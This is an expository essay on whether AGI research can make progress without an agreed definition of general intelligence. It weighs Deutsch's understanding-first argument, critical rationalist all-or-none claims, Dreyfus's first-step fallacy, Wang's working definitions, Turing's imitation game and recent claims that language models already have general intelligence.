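# Whether AGI research can make progress without an agreed definition of general intelligence

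## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Many people use the term for a machine at the human level, but researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the machine must do. Mitchell (2024) writes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in *Science*, that AI researchers still argue over whether the term has a coherent meaning.

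Companies nevertheless report progress toward AGI. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might already have arrived or be close. Some thinkers regard all such reports as empty. They hold an understanding-first view, which says that nobody can claim progress toward AGI without knowing what intelligence is, how to tell whether a system has it, and whether animals have it. Their opponents hold a no-definition-needed view, which says that engineers can improve systems, and see that they have improved, without a settled definition of intelligence.

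The physicist David Deutsch touched on all three questions in an essay, abridged on the Oxford Martin School's site (2012). He wrote that nobody is close to knowing what brains do to achieve their unique abilities. In the mirror test, an animal uses a mirror to infer facts about itself. Deutsch argued that passing it proves little, because a programmer could easily make a computer pass. He also thought that apes lack general intelligence altogether, although some of them pass.

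Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. People read temperatures off mercury columns before thermodynamics explained what temperature is, so a test can exist without a theory. Scientists can also have a theory before they have a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, at which point every known pressure gauge broke down. Physicists had a good theory of pressure, but Bridgman had no way to measure pressures that high, and he needed a new measure for each new record.

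People also answer the question about animals without agreeing on the other two. When the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, collected views on intelligence, Loren Frank of the University of California, San Francisco, described intelligent behaviour as using past experience effectively to make sensible choices. Julia Harris of the Francis Crick Institute tied intelligence to whatever behaviour a species needs in its niche. Another contributor thought all animals are intelligent. Many animals are intelligent by Frank's standard and none are by Deutsch's, even if both would describe the animals' behaviour in the same way.

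The answer about animals matters for machines too. If general intelligence comes in degrees, so that a dog has a little and an ape has more, then a machine might have a little this year and more the next. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, denies that it comes in degrees. According to the post, an entity either is a universal knowledge creator, able to create any knowledge that can be created, as people are, or creates no knowledge at all, as is the case with dogs. If that is right, many small improvements need not bring a machine any nearer to AGI.

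### Kinds of definition

People who ask for a definition of intelligence may want different kinds of definition. A working definition is a provisional statement of what a term covers that is good enough to guide research. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, proposes "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" as a working definition of intelligence. Wang contrasts working definitions with dictionary definitions, which record how people already use a word. The dictionary definition of AI is roughly whatever AI researchers have been doing. That may help a journal editor decide which papers to accept, but Wang thinks it would lead a research project into chaos.

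Wang borrows four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Such a definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. These requirements often conflict, and researchers weight them differently, so two researchers can define intelligence differently without either being wrong.

An operational definition equates a term with the result of a stated test or measurement. Bridgman gave this idea its best-known form in 1927, using length as his main example. We can measure length by laying a metre stick end over end toward a goal post, or by timing a beam of light to the moon and back. Bridgman argued that these two operations strictly define two concepts, and that physicists may call both "length" only because the methods give matching numbers wherever both can be used. By the same reasoning,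 if "intelligence" means a score on one exam, a different exam counts as measuring something else until someone shows that the two sets of scores agree. Philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the strict doctrine as extreme.

A theoretical definition is based on an explanation of how the thing works. The usual example is "Water is H2O", which explains why ice and steam are the same substance and why a clear, tasteless liquid might not be water. People who hold the understanding-first view want this kind of definition for intelligence.

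Readers cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of definition they are reading. Wang presents the phrase about adaptation as a working definition, but in his reply to Wang, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport calls it "only a theory of what intelligence is" and complains that it leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined.

A definition of AGI can be precise even if the field hasn't agreed on it. Suppose a laboratory writes down 500 office tasks, pays professionals to do each of them, and promises to call a system AGI once it matches the median professional on 475. Outsiders could check whether a system had met that standard and still reject the list of tasks.

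Actual definitions tend to be looser. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Google DeepMind researchers went into more detail in 2023, with a scale that runs up to "Superhuman" and a separate distinction between narrow and general systems. But they did not specify which tasks to use or how many tasks make a system general, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out.

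Wang argues that the lack of agreement is a practical problem, because groups that mean different things by "AI" are unlikely to agree on tests and milestones. Wang does not conclude that research should stop until a consensus forms.

### What "progress" can mean

"Progress" is as ambiguous here as "intelligence." It can mean that systems become more capable, so that a new model does things its predecessor could not, or does the same things better. It can mean movement toward a goal, which requires stating the goal and having some way to judge how close the research is to it. It can also mean a better explanation of intelligence.

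Rapaport draws a related distinction, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro, between three kinds of AI research. Researchers who approach AI as engineering extend what people know how to program, using any method that works. Those who approach it as psychology treat programs as theories of human thinking, and those who approach it as philosophy study whether cognition in general is computable. The engineers can make a lot of progress in a decade when the other two groups learn little.

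An invented example shows how the senses of "progress" differ. A laboratory tests models on a 200-question chemistry exam. Last year's model answered 80 questions correctly, and this year's answers 180. If nobody leaked the questions and the marking was fair, the new model is plainly better at answering chemistry questions of this kind, however intelligence is defined.

Now suppose the laboratory's stated goal is a machine that can learn any desk job a person can learn. The exam result doesn't show how far the model is from that goal. The gain might come from a general improvement in reasoning, which would also help with unfamiliar work, or from training on more chemistry textbooks, which would not. To find out, the laboratory would have to try the model on jobs for which it had no special preparation. The score alone also doesn't show whether the laboratory can explain intelligence any better.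 The engineers may have gained the 50 points by making the model bigger, with no idea why that worked, or they may have been testing a theory of how reasoning works, which the score may support.

In much of the dispute over AGI, people use one sense of the term to argue against claims that rely on another. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch held that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". Someone could agree with him and still accept every exam score that an AI company reports.

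Even people who agree on the goal may not be able to measure progress toward it. Goertzel (2014), a researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, thought it might be fairly easy to test for human-level AGI, for example by seeing whether a robot can graduate from a university or a program can pass the Turing test by conversing like a person. Goertzel found it much more contentious how to measure partial progress, which is what companies usually announce.

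### Where the terms come from

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from August 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) used it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They sought funding for ten people to spend two months the following summer studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They started from the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they did not define intelligence.

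After the workshop, a mailing list of interested people opened with a description based on behaviour. For the list's purposes, the problem was to make a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Researchers need much less to act on this description than on the conjecture, because they need only observers who can recognise intelligent behaviour and do not have to describe the features of intelligence first.

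Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, described much the same choice in a statement attached to the proposal. He wanted a machine that showed originality. He could either find out how the brain produces originality and copy it, or take real problems that call for originality and look for a program that solves them. He expected either approach to work eventually, could not tell which would be quicker, and had so far put most of his effort into the first.

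The term "artificial general intelligence" came into wider use in the 2000s. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned some years afterwards that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

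The name caught on with researchers who thought their field had grown too narrow. Mitchell told Scientific American that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do little else. They wanted to get back to broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the new term as an insult to other AI researchers, and points out that "narrow" work on games later helped advance the whole field.

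Goertzel also has reservations about the name, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means. One advantage Goertzel lists is that the name echoes the g factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.

Definitions of AGI have narrowed since then. Early descriptions often included physical work, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable part of that computer work. Anyone who reports two decades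 of progress toward AGI therefore has to specify which of these definitions they mean.

Some of the confusion comes from conflating generality with level of skill, which Musser treats as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but general, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived once machines had language. For people who take the "G" to imply at least human-level skill, AGI clearly had not arrived at that point.

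### Benchmarks and other evidence

Most reports of AI progress rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or visual puzzles, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use the scores, often the percentage correct, to compare AI systems. Benchmarks work best for tasks whose answers can be checked, and McCarthy and colleagues had already described a well-defined problem as one where a mechanical test can decide whether a proposed answer is valid.

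Benchmark scores are good evidence of capability on the tasks they test. David Rein, of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, told Science News that they give reasonable information for comparing models but little about what the models can do in the real world. Mitchell has a similar worry about machines that take the bar exam. A person who passes can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Benchmark gains are therefore evidence of progress toward AGI only to the extent that they carry over to unfamiliar work outside the tests.

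Other evidence bears on whether a definition has to come first. If one science made real advances before anyone could define its central terms, then science does not always need definitions first, though intelligence might still be an exception. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written formal definitions of intelligence, which can show whether precision is available now and whether it yields a test that anyone can run. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring human intelligence while arguing about what it is. Their experience can show how far measurement gets without an agreed theory, and what happens when a machine takes a test designed for people.

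Animal experiments can test the claim that general intelligence is all-or-none by showing whether flexible learning varies by degrees across species. They also require experimenters to assess intelligence without written exams or verbal explanations. Surveys of researchers and disputes over whether AGI has already arrived can show how often people looking at the same system disagree about what it can do, and how often they disagree only about what to call it.

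## The argument that understanding must come first

The fullest statement of the understanding-first view is *Creative blocks*, an essay that David Deutsch wrote for the online magazine Aeon in 2012. Deutsch believes that AGI is possible and that somebody will eventually build one. His complaint is that AI researchers have spent their time on something else. The argument has five steps:

1. Computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, brains included, in as much detail as anyone wants. Some possible program is therefore an AGI.
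2. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. People do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
3. This ability differs in kind from what all other software does, so programmers will not reach it by improving the software they already have.
4. Nobody has a theory of how the ability works, and without a theory nobody can say which programs have it or are close to having it.
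5. The field of AGI therefore "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence".

Few AI researchers would quarrel with the universality of computation, which Deutsch writes was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, raises a more basic doubt, that no algorithm may be able to recognise anything. A machine must recognise a thing before it can apply a rule to it. If recognition also worked by rules, the machine would first have to recognise whatever those rules applied to, and so on in a circle. Programs that label photographs are strong evidence against this, because they identify cats and road signs by running algorithms, although nobody ever managed to write down rules for what a cat looks like.

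The claim that general intelligence differs in kind is much more contentious. Deutsch says that programmers cannot specify it as they specify everything else a program does. In his example, a customer who wants software to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit can list the correct answers in advance, and the programmers can check their work against the list. But a customer who wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies, can't list the acceptable explanations, because anything on the list would no longer be new. The programmers would have to know what sort of process creates explanations, and nobody knows that.

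Deutsch's argument is a good one against defining AGI by a list of outputs. But programmers can also specify a task by saying how to check the result. Mathematicians cannot write out a proof that nobody has found, but proof-checking software can confirm a correct one, so programmers can build a system to search for answers they don't have. Deutsch's argument is more convincing for dark matter, because physicists have no mechanical way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

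Deutsch blames the missing theory on bad philosophy. He follows the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that people guess at theories and use observations to find the errors, rather than extracting theories from observations. In the version of the essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, Deutsch says most people working on AGI assume the opposite and imagine a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas. He compares this to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes two more lines from the full essay. In one, Deutsch accuses computer scientists of keeping behaviourism alive after psychologists had largely given it up. In the other, he says that expecting an AGI without a detailed understanding of how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough.

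Some readers rejected the "no progress" verdict outright. The commenter who noticed the arrogance also considered probabilistic graphical models an important advance. These models let a program reason about uncertain causes and effects. The example doesn't settle much, because Deutsch could agree that the models were an advance in software and still deny that they brought anyone closer to AGI.

Ben Goertzel's reply, *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*, was more damaging because it offered another explanation for the same facts. Goertzel agreed that AGI was possible and had been slow to arrive. He blamed weak computers, a lack of money for AGI research rather than narrower projects, and the difficulty of integration. In his view, a mind has many parts that do little on their own, and researchers must build and connect most of them before they see anything impressive. A field in that position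 could make progress for years without impressive results.

If Goertzel was right about hardware and money, more of both should have produced broader systems. Since 2012 they have, though mostly through very large neural networks rather than the many-part designs he favoured. Deutsch's diagnosis is also consistent with this, because he denied only that improvements in software would add up to an AGI.

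### All or nothing

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* takes the claim about a difference in kind further. The post uses critical rationalism, which is Popper's theory of knowledge, with additions by Deutsch, to argue that a knowledge creator cannot be partly universal.

The author compares minds to computers. Manufacturers put general-purpose chips in washing machines because it is easier to make a universal chip and program it than to make one that can run only some programs. The author thinks minds are similar. Guessing and criticising work on any problem, and confining them to a few subjects would take extra effort, so anything that can create some knowledge can create all of it. The author therefore concludes that AI will arrive in a jump, and believes human intelligence did too, when some change, perhaps a small one, gave our ancestors this general ability.

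The history of computing supports only part of this. Computing did make a jump to universality, in that a machine with a short list of simple operations can run any program. But engineers had made useful limited machines, such as mechanical calculators, for centuries before that, and programmers still use deliberately limited languages for jobs such as searching text. Universal chips are cheap for companies that already know how to design them. This history doesn't rule out that nature or an AI laboratory could produce a mind that creates knowledge about some things but can't about others.

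Universal machines also differ enormously in what they get done. One commenter proposed a chess match between two copies of the same program, with the commenter's copy running on the hardware used for a leading chess AI and the author's on a 486, a personal computer chip from 1989. The author held that hardware speed is not what limits the creation of knowledge. Deutsch is less strict. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says that a pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would think ten times as much. So even if universality is all-or-none, universal minds differ in how much knowledge they create.

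The post uses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as its main example of something that is not a step toward AI. AlphaGo can't learn to ride a bicycle or write a forum post. According to the author, it doesn't create knowledge even about Go, because its programmers did the creative work and it only uses the result.

Commenters replied by citing AlphaZero, a later program that started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and became superhuman at all three by playing against itself. Defenders of the post answered that AlphaZero couldn't work out the rules of a game, as people can. They added that its developers had chosen a kind of problem on which self-play works, and that knowing self-play suits chess but not poetry is itself knowledge about the subject. One defender wanted to see results in very different fields, such as architecture, cancer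 research, knitting and the design of dog toys.

Another commenter brought up Adam and Eve, two "robot scientists" that form hypotheses, choose experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and run the experiments in an automated laboratory. They rediscovered parts of yeast biology and learned new things about some yeast genes. The commenter thought this refuted the post, because such a machine created knowledge in one area but would never run a nail salon. The author answered that anything able to create knowledge in several disparate domains would be a universal knowledge creator, and that critical rationalists would happily say so. The author also held that AI would not arrive gradually, just as the universal computer had not.

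That answer at least specifies something that could count as success, but it does not explain the discoveries about yeast genes. Nobody had told the robots what those genes did, so the programmers could have supplied only the method of finding out. If supplying the method means that the programmers created the knowledge, then evolution created everything people have ever discovered, because it supplied the human brain. The author can't accept that, and so needs some other reason to credit human discoveries to people and the robots' discoveries to their programmers.

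### Why the argument depends on apes and dogs

Deutsch compares humans with other apes to estimate how hard AGI will be. He argues that humans can create explanations and other apes can't, so the instructions for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, although "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever".

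If apes instead have a modest amount of the same ability, the few genetic differences might have enlarged it, for example by making the brain bigger or childhood longer. The DNA evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits Deutsch's. So the jump premise loses much of its support if the ability varies by degrees across species.

The LessWrong thread shows how hard it can be to test the matter. Critical rationalists define knowledge as information that solves a problem, and one reader asked whether a dog that learns to open a box of food has created some. The author said it hasn't, because evolution produced the dog's algorithms and experience only tunes them, whereas a child who opens the same box creates the knowledge afresh. A critic replied that this made the claim impossible to refute, because any clever thing an animal did would count as tuning.

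The critics then raised an awkward case, orcas that catch seal pups by briefly stranding themselves on the beach. Only two pods were known to do this, and there was evidence that adults taught it to their young. A defender of the post guessed that the cause was genetic. Researchers could check that guess, for instance by seeing whether orcas from other pods develop the habit when they grow up beside seal beaches. But if defenders can propose a more flexible genetic program whenever such a check goes against them, we can't use the all-or-none claim to predict what animals will do.

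Deutsch cites the primatologist Richard Byrne's research on gorillas as showing that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what they are for. In the interview with Sana, he adds that apes can copy simple actions but fail when an action's purpose is at all complex. Experimenters can test both claims by giving apes tasks that they could solve only by understanding the purpose.

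The theory also has to fit people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Deutsch that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people fail at tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Critical rationalists usually reply by appealing to potential. The LessWrong author points out that our ancestors on the savannah couldn't build a nuclear reactor but had the potential to. One of the thread's critics compared this to counting oneself among the people who have been to the moon because one hopes to be an astronaut.

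Deutsch needs the distinction between potential and performance for his own history of the mind. He thinks *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could already create explanations, because they made technology that seems too intricate to have come from genes alone, yet they improved almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. On this account, a creature can have full general intelligence and hardly show it. A lack of invention is therefore weak evidence that apes, or any other creatures, lack general intelligence, and the case about apes depends mostly on experiments that test what they understand.

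### Deutsch since 2025

Deutsch told Sana that large language models help him write perhaps twice as fast, and that he hopes they will keep improving. He said they are going in "a great direction", but that it is almost the opposite of the direction of AGI.

Deutsch means "opposite" literally. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of another of Deutsch's talks, records the same claim that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. Engineers improve an ordinary program by getting it to meet a fixed objective more reliably, but Deutsch thinks a person has to be able to drop the objective. He gives the example of a gardener, who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps guessing at it while working. In his 2012 essay he had already warned that people who build programs unable to violate preset constraints are engineering away creativity. The editorial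 introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, describes him as pleading for AGI to be free to conjecture.

When Sana's hosts asked what would be a sign of AGI, he said it would be a published book or paper, not something in a machine. In it, somebody would say what characterises general intelligence and explain why people had been wrong to think it was something else. Programmers could then write a program with that property. This is the understanding-first view in its purest form, since no system's performance would count as a sign.

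But Deutsch conceded more when he spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* reports that Altman asked him to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Altman asked whether this would convince Deutsch, and SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes his reply: "I think it would, yes."

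The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* helps explain why the story mattered so much. Deutsch says that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software. In his view, we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, and human thinking mainly consists of choosing motivations. A correct theory of quantum gravity would not be enough to show general intelligence without a believable account of where the problem came from.

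The concession is still serious, because Altman's GPT-8 could pass before anyone had published a theory of general intelligence. By Deutsch's own judgement, then, people could recognise an AGI without understanding how it works. This leaves a narrower version of his fourth step. Perhaps people could recognise a finished AGI from its work and its history, but could not tell beforehand whether a given system was halfway there.

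No system has passed the test. In November 2026 a Stanford physicist released a paper that claimed to present a quantum theory of gravity, and credited GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with help. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judged that the paper did not come close to such a theory. Its approach had stalled in the 1980s over problems that the paper left unsolved, sidestepped or assumed away. Oppenheim still thinks that AI will probably succeed eventually.

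### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics has moved faster. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the results of November 2026 included a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. If "progress" has its ordinary meaning of greater capability, this is progress on a scale that hardly anyone expected in 2012.

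An AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would also challenge the all-or-none view. Critical rationalists define knowledge as information that solves a problem, so the proof would be new knowledge. Someone who holds the view would have to say either that the AI is a universal knowledge creator or that people supplied the knowledge.

The second answer has some support. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the results an unqualified achievement but stresses that humans gave the machines both the problems and the record of earlier work on them. VentureBeat also notes that researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to their subject and start asking what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who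 hosted the essay on his blog, says its theme is that deciding what mathematics is worth doing is a last stronghold for human mathematicians. Deutsch thinks current AI does not choose problems.

Human mathematicians, however, also work on problems that others posed and read earlier papers. We credit a doctoral student who proves a supervisor's conjecture with creating knowledge. If the machines fall short because they don't choose their own problems, they do differ from people, but they still create knowledge on problems that others chose. The LessWrong post says that such a half-general creator cannot exist.

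A defender could also say that a proof is not an explanation. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. A proof checker can certify that every step follows without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. But some proofs bring new ideas that people can learn from and use elsewhere, so this objection has to be judged case by case and can't rule out all machine proofs in advance.

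Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is impatient with people who shrug off each AI achievement and say they will reconsider after the next one. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated AI solutions to the great mathematical problems as the time to panic. This criticism doesn't really apply to Deutsch, who said in 2012 that he was looking for something other than performance, and who accepted Altman's quantum gravity test before the proofs appeared. But his consistency also means that the proofs can't refute the "no progress" claim as he means it. They can only show that systems making no progress toward AGI, in his sense, can do a great deal that people once thought would require it.

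### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar verdict on AI without drawing on Popper. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the first-step fallacy. Researchers commit it when they treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to full AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but it can never get the monkey there.

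Melanie Mitchell made the same point in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, arguing that it is a mistake to place narrow intelligence on a continuum with general intelligence. People had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as steps toward general AI. Mitchell agreed with Dreyfus that researchers who assumed steady progress from narrow to general intelligence kept running into the same obstacle, machines' lack of common sense.

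This argument needs far weaker premises than Deutsch's. Dreyfus and Mitchell need only point out that an approach can look promising and still fall short of AGI. They don't have to define general intelligence, or claim that it is all-or-none or that dogs lack it. Their conclusion is also weaker, that a gain on one task doesn't prove that the method behind it leads to AGI, though it might.

The comparison with the monkey persuades us partly because we know how far away the moon is and what a rocket does. Someone who knew neither couldn't tell a dead end from a slow start. Critics of AI are in the same position. Without a theory of intelligence, neither they nor their opponents can show whether today's methods are a dead end or a slow start.

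However, evidence can make Dreyfus's view more or less likely. If a method of building AI stalled, like a monkey at the top of its tree, and each new skill needed its own special engineering, that would favour Dreyfus. The comparison looks weaker when one method keeps carrying over to new kinds of task. The prediction about common sense has also held up poorly, at least for questions in words, since language models now easily handle many everyday situations that defeated older programs. Dreyfus thought that common sense depended on having a body, and robots that work in cluttered homes would be a better test of that claim.

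### Choosing a definition and choosing a path

Pei Wang made an even milder complaint in 2019. Wang argued that a working definition commits its users to a direction of research, and that people who follow different definitions will reach different results. Wang did not say that AI had made no progress, or that researchers must explain intelligence before they can build it.

Wang sorts definitions of AI by the respect in which the machine should resemble a human mind. Researchers who want it to resemble the brain in structure will model neurons. Those who care about outward behaviour will build programs that pass for human in conversation. Those who want human capabilities will look for hard problems to solve, with chess as the classic case. Deep Blue was a major success for this group but irrelevant to those modelling the brain. Others try to reproduce functions such as perception, planning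 and learning, often one at a time. Wang prefers to copy a principle, that of adapting without ever having enough knowledge or resources. By that standard, a program that sorts a list with a fixed, guaranteed method is not intelligent, however fast it runs.

Deutsch's definition of intelligence, "the ability to create new explanations", can be judged by the four criteria that Wang took from Carnap. It is simple, and its boundary is perfectly sharp if the critical rationalists are right. It is some way from common usage, since most people would call a clever dog intelligent. It does worst on fruitfulness. The LessWrong post admits that critical rationalists cannot yet formalise "idea", "explanation" or "criticism", and expects the programming to be relatively easy once they can. Until then, the definition gives an engineer very little to do. OpenAI's definition, about outperforming humans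 at most economically valuable work, suggests plenty of things to build but has a blurry boundary.

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper, including Rapaport's, and the commentators disagreed about how to define intelligence. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, preferred John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. That definition centres on goals, while Wang's centres on scarcity and adaptation. The roboticist Alan Winfield called his commentary *Intelligence Is Not One Thing*. If Winfield is right, the search for a single correct definition will fail, and researchers will be unable to meet a demand that they complete it before reporting progress.

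If Wang is right that definitions set the path of research, groups with different definitions should use different methods. That was largely true when some researchers were modelling brains and others were writing chess programs, but it is much less true now. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value and Google DeepMind by levels of performance and generality, yet both train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. They settled on that method mainly because it worked. Their definitions may still influence which products they build and which results they announce.

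### Building AGI and claiming progress toward it

Only Deutsch argues that people cannot build AGI without first understanding it. His comparison with flying skyscrapers is about building AGI, as is his statement that developing it at all requires philosophical progress first. The fallacy Dreyfus describes and Wang's definitions leave open the possibility that someone will build AGI by trial and error.

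Human intelligence, which evolved, is the one known case of general intelligence arising without a designer who understood it. Deutsch's own account makes this example stronger. He told Sana that creativity evolved to help early humans pick up cultural knowledge from one another, by working out what another person was doing and why. People used it freely to improve their tools and theories only much later. On that account, the ability to explain anything was a by-product of selection for a more limited ability.

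Engineers might repeat the accident. They already train systems to absorb the written record of human culture, and the training selects whatever internal machinery does the job best, without anyone designing it. Deutsch can reply that evolution had vastly more time, and that a language model predicts what people write without having to guess what they mean. Both replies might be correct, but they are claims about how particular training methods work. Experiments can provide evidence for or against them, and they do not show that understanding must come first in principle.

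His case against claiming progress is harder to dismiss. Someone who reports that a model is closer to AGI than its predecessor needs a reason to think the improvement leads toward AGI, and a higher score alone isn't enough. But progress can happen before anyone can justifiably claim it. If a laboratory stumbled on an AGI next year, historians could identify which earlier systems had been steps toward it, including some whose builders had the wrong theory or none.

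## The argument that progress needs no definition

The view that progress needs no definition goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that if the meaning of the words depended on how people commonly use them, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game.

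In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether a machine in the man's place would fool the interrogator as often. In the version now known as the Turing test, the players are a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to say which is the person.

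Anyone can run this game and count the results. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on whether this prediction has come true. Typed answers hide the players' looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame.

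Winning Turing's imitation game doesn't settle whether a machine is thinking. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he conceded that he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute. Many writers have read him as giving an operational definition of thinking, although he said in a later discussion that he did not want to define it. He also accepted that a machine might lose because it thought so differently from us, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Turing therefore treated winning as good evidence of thinking and losing as weak evidence against it, whereas a definition would have to settle both cases.

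### The argument from clear cases

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, one of Turing's critics, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, we couldn't know that other people think either. He said that people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it.

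In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, make a similar argument about today's machines. They start from clear cases. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. They think that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous), but that we can recognise the clear cases without one.

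Chen and colleagues then consider how we recognise intelligence in one another. We see how people talk and solve problems and, without looking inside their heads, conclude that they are intelligent because that best explains what we see. No single test decides the matter, but evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same inference to large language models and conclude that, by reasonable standards, these models already have general intelligence.

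They sort the evidence into tiers. According to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, the Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. In February they judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they did not think general intelligence required the third.

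Much of the article answers objections, including the objection that language models lack agency because they act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They think such an oracle would count as intelligent, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, found this argument far too quick. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle could answer every question correctly without forming a goal, so the example will persuade only people who already think that intelligence does not require goals.

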